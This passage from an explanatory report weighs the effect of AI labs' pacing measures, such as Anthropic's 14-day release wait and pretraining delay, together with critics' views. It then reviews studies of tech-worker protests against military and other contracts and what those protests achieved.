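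But this calculation overstates the effect of a single wait, because progress continues during Anthropic's waiting period. The researchers lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. If each new model lets them work 25% faster than the last, then in 14 days with the old model they do work that would take about 11 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by about three days.

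On the other hand, if the company trained six such models before AI took over its research completely, it would lose about 17 days in total to the waits, slightly more than the length of one wait. The loss would be larger if each new model brought a larger gain in speed, which is also when a waiting period would be most useful.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has modelled these effects in more detail. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The group assumed that companies would apply the waiting periods throughout the acceleration.

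| Measure | Doublings lost if all progress stopped once | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 0.13 | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 0.38 | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Proposed legal wait of 60–90 days | 0.55–0.82 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay has much less effect in the model than a repeated 14-day wait, although it sounds like the larger concession. Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thought the estimate of two to three days was slightly too low. All these figures are uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a much greater slowdown, though that aim could as easily have led it to exaggerate the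 benefits of waiting as to play them down.

The measures are small by the standard Amodei set in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. The group estimates that even the longest legal waiting period he proposed would add less than half a year, unless the agency extended it.

### Critics who want more

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, did a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before losing control of them and that nothing would advance during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days of delay. He thought both assumptions were generous and still found the offer almost too inadequate for words. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand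 Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and after the second he revised the proposed speed to 85.

Häggström objected mainly that Amodei would adopt the longer wait only if competitors did too. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. He was taking a side in a wider debate that autumn about whether OpenAI, Anthropic and their individual employees should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against this, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin criticised Alexander's reasoning.

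Amodei replied in his second essay that a halt was neither feasible nor desirable. He believed that AI could be very beneficial, that careful developers could build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. If Anthropic stopped believing that safe development was possible, he wrote, "we would stop". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a numerical example of the argument. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40% by stopping alone.

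Those numbers don't account for Anthropic's own effect on the speed of the race. Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If rivals would have moved more slowly without competition from Anthropic, the 60% could be too low, and the case for stopping would be stronger. He has a good reply for 2026, because OpenAI and Google would continue at nearly full speed without Anthropic, but it is a weaker defence of the earlier decisions that created the race.

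The AI Futures Project disagreed with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China was much shorter, so the group wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The group welcomed the waiting period and supported the proposed testing and evaluators, but it preferred direct limits on the computing power companies could use for AI research over rules that depended on judging how dangerous each model was.

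### Critics who want no slowdown

Other critics fear that any American slowdown would let China catch up. Axios added the economic objection that about 40% of the stock market and much of Americans' wealth depend on expectations about AI. Mowshowitz reported that some opponents of the July statement thought any system for controlling AI development worldwide could lead to "international tyranny."

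Amodei accepts part of the objection about China, so he combines pacing with limits on exports of advanced chips. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If only the American side slows down, a six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to hold China back. Better protection for model weights also helps against China directly, since a stolen model would shorten the American lead by far more than six weeks.

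### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI had stopped some of its training months before Anthropic did. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause, and OpenAI deactivated and locked away the research model involved. The pause was short, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Altman had described the pause by about the time the July statement came out, so the signatures could not have caused it.

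OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules on 6 September, the day before Coxon resigned. In October, Altman explained to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

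Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Regulators could give every company the same text and compare the results. However, companies also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to complete tasks. That can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so companies could comply with a limit on perplexity alone and still make their models much more capable.

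An OpenAI spokesperson said in November that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but it has not announced a waiting period like Anthropic's. As far as is publicly known, Google and Meta have announced neither a waiting period nor a training delay, although Hassabis supported the September essay and senior people at both companies signed the July statement. The two laboratories that endorsed the statement are the only ones known to have slowed anything down.

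### How much credit the staff deserve

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September, and neither was pressure from employees. He did name his employees, alongside his co-founders, as people who had "grappled" with AI's risks and benefits, and he took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employee statement, which he linked to. Coxon's resignation may have affected when the essay appeared, but Amodei had probably prepared most of it by then, since a plan with new commitments for the company would have been hard to put together in five days.

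In the second essay, he described employees' influence more definitely, though he was writing about people choosing where to work. He wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is Belfield's argument about scarce researchers, which a manager is using to put pressure on his competitors. The account is also flattering to Anthropic. Mowshowitz worried that applicants might praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, misleading rivals about what attracts people.

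Staff were pressing for more by the time Anthropic acted. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the newest internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with the danger or would put profit first. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the pretraining delay in response, so the company had decided on it before the article appeared. The internal arguments could still have contributed to that decision.

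On the outcome scale, the pretraining delay counts as a project delayed, and the waiting period and outside evaluators count as new company policy. The employee statement probably had a modest effect on these measures. Amodei had signed it himself and had worried about AI's dangers since before he founded the company, so he might well have taken these steps without it. Anthropic's safety researchers contributed more through their ordinary work, because they supplied much of the evidence that current models misbehave and would have to make use of any time the company gained. This partly supports the argument that safety research helps make limits on capabilities work possible, but so far the limits have come from managers who already agreed with the researchers.

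## What surveys and comparisons of many protests show

A single protest cannot show how often employees change a company's decision, so researchers have surveyed technology workers about their views and compiled large collections of protests. In the surveys, AI specialists often object to weapons but much less often to military work as a whole. The collections show which tactics employees use, but none gives a reliable success rate.

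### What technology workers object to

Belfield reports that 16% of AI workers and 5% of all technology workers had left a company over harmful products. These figures come from a 2019 survey of about 1,000 people by the British think tank Doteveryone. Among all technology workers, 28% had seen decisions about a product that they thought could harm people or society, and 18% of those had left as a result (0.28 × 0.18 = 5%). Among AI workers, 59% had seen such decisions and 27% of those had left (0.59 × 0.27 = 16%).

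AI workers were therefore about twice as likely to see a problem, and those who saw one were about 50% more likely to leave over it, but nearly three-quarters of them stayed. AI workers were a small part of the sample, so their figures are imprecise, and people who leave a job for several reasons may remember the most principled one. The question also covered every kind of harm, so the answers are weak evidence about military contracts.

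Two other surveys from the same period did ask about military work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States. About 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative. Respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics software. Only about one in six of those contacted replied, and people with strong views may have been the most likely to reply.

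The two sets of answers are compatible because "military work" covers very different kinds of work. An engineer may refuse to build software that selects people to kill and still be happy to help an army deliver food after an earthquake or protect its payroll from hackers. Some people care how directly their own work contributes to a death. Others accept that a country needs armed forces but want a human to decide whether to kill. Google's 2018 principles, which excluded weapons but allowed cybersecurity and search and rescue, were probably close to what many AI specialists wanted.

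This also helps explain why only some of the employees who would oppose a weapons project sign a letter against all military work. But a survey that asks about logistics and weapons separately cannot show whether an employee would support a contract for a general-purpose model, which the Pentagon can use for both.

All three surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, any of which could have changed opinions in either direction. More recent figures either come from narrower groups, such as the union members who voted at DeepMind in 2026, or, as in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, concern unwelcome requests in general rather than defence. Letters offer a different measure because signing one carries some risk, but they count only people willing to act.

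### What the collections of protests contain

Most researchers use an archive called Collective Action in Tech, which former technology workers, union organisers and a sociologist set up. Its founders searched a news database for articles with a word such as "petition" or "strike" within 25 words of a word such as "employee". An entry must involve at least two workers, a cause that matters outside the company and some attempt to reach people beyond the group. The archive therefore excludes lone resignations, although several of the best-known objectors to military work acted alone.

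Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who maintain the archive, found in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024) that only 25 of the more than 300 actions it lists between 2010 and 2020 involved AI. Ten of the 25 were protests against particular corporate contracts. They define AI workers broadly, to include people whose work an algorithm controls. One example is a lawsuit by British Uber drivers, who presented more than 1,000 cases of dismissal by the company's software.

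Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use these cases to explain why workers turn to protest. Someone first identifies a harm, managers then decide whether it counts as one under the company's rules, and the company responds. Workers protest when they disagree with managers at one of these steps. They give three reasons why they should have a say: the system affects them directly, they should control what becomes of their work, and they know the system better than outsiders do. The Uber drivers could give the first reason, but engineers who oppose a military contract usually have to rely on the other two because the people at risk are far away.

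Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, sorted the archive's entries on ethical issues into 150 separate actions, using the political scientist Gene Sharp's 1973 list of 198 methods of nonviolent protest. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150 actions. There were also 13 assemblies, 11 protest strikes and 9 new institutions such as unions, but no strike by a majority of a workforce.

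A third count covers only Google and Microsoft but includes people acting alone. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, identified 153 actions up to March 2025 from an initial set of 11,859 articles in American newspapers. They included 33 anonymous leaks, 33 quiet internal protests such as petitions, 25 lawsuits, and 7 public resignations in protest. The most common cause was working conditions, with 43 actions. Palestine accounted for 15, other military matters for 7, and immigration enforcement and censorship for 5 each. These four causes made up about a fifth of the total.

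Abdalla found that reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Employees may have become more cautious after the dismissals at Google, or newspapers may have lost interest. The counts are consistent with either explanation, and they are far from complete. Only about 40% of the actions also appear in the Collective Action in Tech archive, which covers the whole technology industry but leaves out people acting alone. That archive also relies on English-language news, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that seven American companies account for 58% of its entries.

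### What protests lead to inside a company

*Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) compared technology professionals' social activism, which concerns a company's effect on the world, with their labour activism, which concerns matters such as pay and conditions. It found that labour activism was more likely at a company six months to a year after employees there had taken part in social activism.

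Tan and colleagues explain this by arguing that professionals want their work to benefit society and protest when they think it doesn't. Protesting together creates solidarity, but it also brings them into conflict with managers, which gives them a reason to organise over their own treatment. DeepMind's union drive fits the pattern because it began over military contracts, although its main demands still concern those contracts.

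The order of events supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Even if that explanation is wrong, a company with distrustful staff and heavy-handed managers might see both kinds of protest, with the social kind first because it needs less organisation. The finding is also about what employees do next, and a protest can lead to a union without changing the contract that provoked it.

### How often protest changes a decision

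None of these counts can show how often protest works. Abdalla did not record outcomes. Boag and colleagues point out that the archive lists individual actions rather than whole campaigns, often omits the number of participants, and cannot show what a particular letter contributed to a later result.

Boag and colleagues describe three campaigns they consider successful: the protest against Maven, the campaign against police use of face recognition, and the Never Again pledge of December 2016. In the face recognition campaign, academics, civil rights groups and the protests of 2020 probably mattered more than Amazon's staff did. In the Never Again pledge, 2,843 technology workers promised not to help build databases that target people by religion or national origin. Donald Trump had said during his election campaign that he would set up a database of Muslims. Before the pledge, Twitter was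 the only large technology company that had publicly opposed the idea. Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and others opposed it afterward.

The Trump administration did not pursue a registry. The pledge probably helped bring about the companies' statements, which count as new company policy. Its effect on the government is much less certain, because the administration may have had legal or political reasons to drop the idea. Companies also gave up little by refusing to help with a registry that did not exist.

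Pi and colleagues come closest to a systematic record of outcomes in their study of 43 disputes over AI. They looked for four kinds of result:

- a remedy for the people affected, such as compensation
- a repair to the AI system, or its withdrawal
- a wider change in policy or practice
- little or no change, or a dispute still unresolved

One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because a reviewer had found more evidence, and resolved the disagreements together.

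Totalling the outcomes in Pi and colleagues' table gives some concrete change in 30 of the 43 cases (70%) and withdrawal of the system in 16. The 70% is not a general success rate for protest, because the researchers chose well-documented, prominent disputes and stopped when new ones no longer added new patterns. One of their sources was an earlier study of organisations that had discontinued an algorithm, which favours successes. Most of the disputes also involved patients, students, consumers or regulators. Only Maven and Nimbus were staff protests over military work, and Pi and colleagues coded Maven as a withdrawal with a wider policy change and Nimbus as unresolved.

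| Study | What it counts | How it treats success |
|---|---|---|
| Nedzhvetskaya and Tan | 25 collective actions involving AI, 2010–2020 | Explains why workers protest |
| Boag and colleagues | 150 collective actions over ethics | Describes three chosen successes |
| Abdalla | 153 actions at Google and Microsoft | Asks activists for their opinions |
| Tan and colleagues | Social and labour activism at the same companies | Measures later activism |
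| Pi and colleagues | 43 disputes over AI | Codes results, but for prominent cases |

The coding of Maven also depends on when researchers stop following the case. Pi and colleagues treat the dispute as settled within the year, which is accurate for Google's decision. A study that followed the case to 2026 would have to add that Palantir took over the work and that Google removed its weapons pledge. Maven also appears in Belfield's review and in Abdalla's introduction, so these works partly rely on the same success and don't provide independent evidence that protest succeeds.

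### Which tactics activists believe in

Abdalla surveyed current and recent employees of Google and Microsoft who had taken part in protests. Respondents saw four tactics at a time and picked the one they thought had the most impact and the one they thought had the least, then did the same for risk. A tactic's score is the share of times they ranked it highest minus the share of times they ranked it lowest, so it runs from −1 to 1.

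| Tactic | Risk | Impact | Immediate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a union | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Strike | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Disruptive protest at work | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Leaking under one's own name | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Leaking anonymously | −0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Refusing to build something | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Petition or internal discussion | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
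| Quitting quietly | −0.05 | −0.75 | −0.73 |

The activists thought a union would have a large effect but not quickly, which is a fair description of a union's prospects at DeepMind. They also rated anonymous leaks as fairly effective and much safer than most tactics. That matches what happened with Dragonfly and with Microsoft's storage of Palestinians' phone calls, where leaks probably had more effect than letters.

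Only five people completed the whole exercise. Their rankings were consistent, but they could have agreed and still been wrong. They gave sit-ins and similar disruptions a high score, although the Nimbus sit-ins led to about 50 dismissals and no change. They gave their highest impact score to attacks on infrastructure. The 153 actions include no such attacks, so the score cannot come from experience of them at these companies.

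Abdalla argues that the movement needs a "radical flank", a group whose more extreme demands and tactics make moderate colleagues look reasonable. Abdalla acknowledges that the research on such groups is mixed, because they can also provoke repression or discredit the whole cause. Google's managers conceded nothing to the moderate opponents of Nimbus after the sit-ins.

### Conditions for success

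Boag and colleagues take their main explanation from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who argues that workers need a lot of power to win expensive concessions. A vocal minority of janitors could win a campaign because their demands cost employers little, while nurses who want more staff on every ward may have to strike. Boag and colleagues write that in 2017 and 2018, 1% to 3% of a company's workers could sometimes win by creating bad publicity. Managers then learned that they could wait for the publicity to pass.

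This fits the concessions on exit agreements at OpenAI and DeepMind, where the companies lost almost nothing by conceding. But it is hard to measure in advance how much a company would lose. GitHub kept its small contract with the immigration agency ICE despite protests from hundreds of employees and more than 700 outside developers. Anyone can say afterwards that GitHub must have had more to lose than the contract, perhaps because of the precedent, but an explanation that is adjusted to fit each result can't be disproved.

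A small group of workers may be enough to influence a company that can't operate without them. McAlevey's example is a pork factory where the workers who unloaded the pigs could stop the whole production line. Boag and colleagues looked for a similar group in technology and found only the Group of Nine at Google, whom the company could have replaced. Researchers who train leading AI models might be harder to replace, but no such group has yet stopped work over a military contract.

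Among the factors that may help protests succeed, clear evidence of harm has the strongest support. Pi and colleagues found that people won quickly when the harm was tangible, one organisation was plainly responsible and it had a cheap alternative. At Stanford University in 2020, an algorithm allocated medical residents only seven of the first 5,000 doses of a Covid vaccine. They protested, and Stanford abandoned the algorithm the same year. Employees who oppose a military contract rarely have evidence like this, because the customer's use is secret and the harm may not have happened yet. Microsoft's decision in 2025 fits the finding because it came after reporters had named a unit and described the data that the unit stored.

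When the harm has not yet happened and the demand threatens a company's main business, Pi and colleagues suggest collecting evidence and winning procedural safeguards before asking for withdrawal. They coded one of their examples, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, as having no real outcome. The employees who asked in 2026 for the means to pace AI, rather than for a pause, followed a similar strategy.

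Even a formal victory may take years of further pressure to enforce. In another case, disabled people in Idaho won a settlement in 2017 over an algorithm that had cut their care budgets, and the state had still not fully carried out the settlement by 2026. Employees who win a change in company policy are in a weaker position, because no court will make managers keep it.

Working with journalists probably helps too, but collections built from news reports can't show how much, because they include only protests that received coverage. The effect of timing is even harder to assess, because none of these studies compares protests before a contract is signed with protests afterwards. The Maven protest succeeded five months or more after Google had signed, helped by a renewal date, and Google signed its classified contract in 2026 on the day employees asked it not to. Both cases differ from the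 reasonable expectation that refusing a contract is easier than breaking one.

A fair test of whether protests affect company decisions would start from a complete list of a company's sensitive contracts, including those nobody opposed and those managers quietly turned down. Only the company has such a list. With it, researchers could compare similar contracts with and without a protest and check the results several years later.
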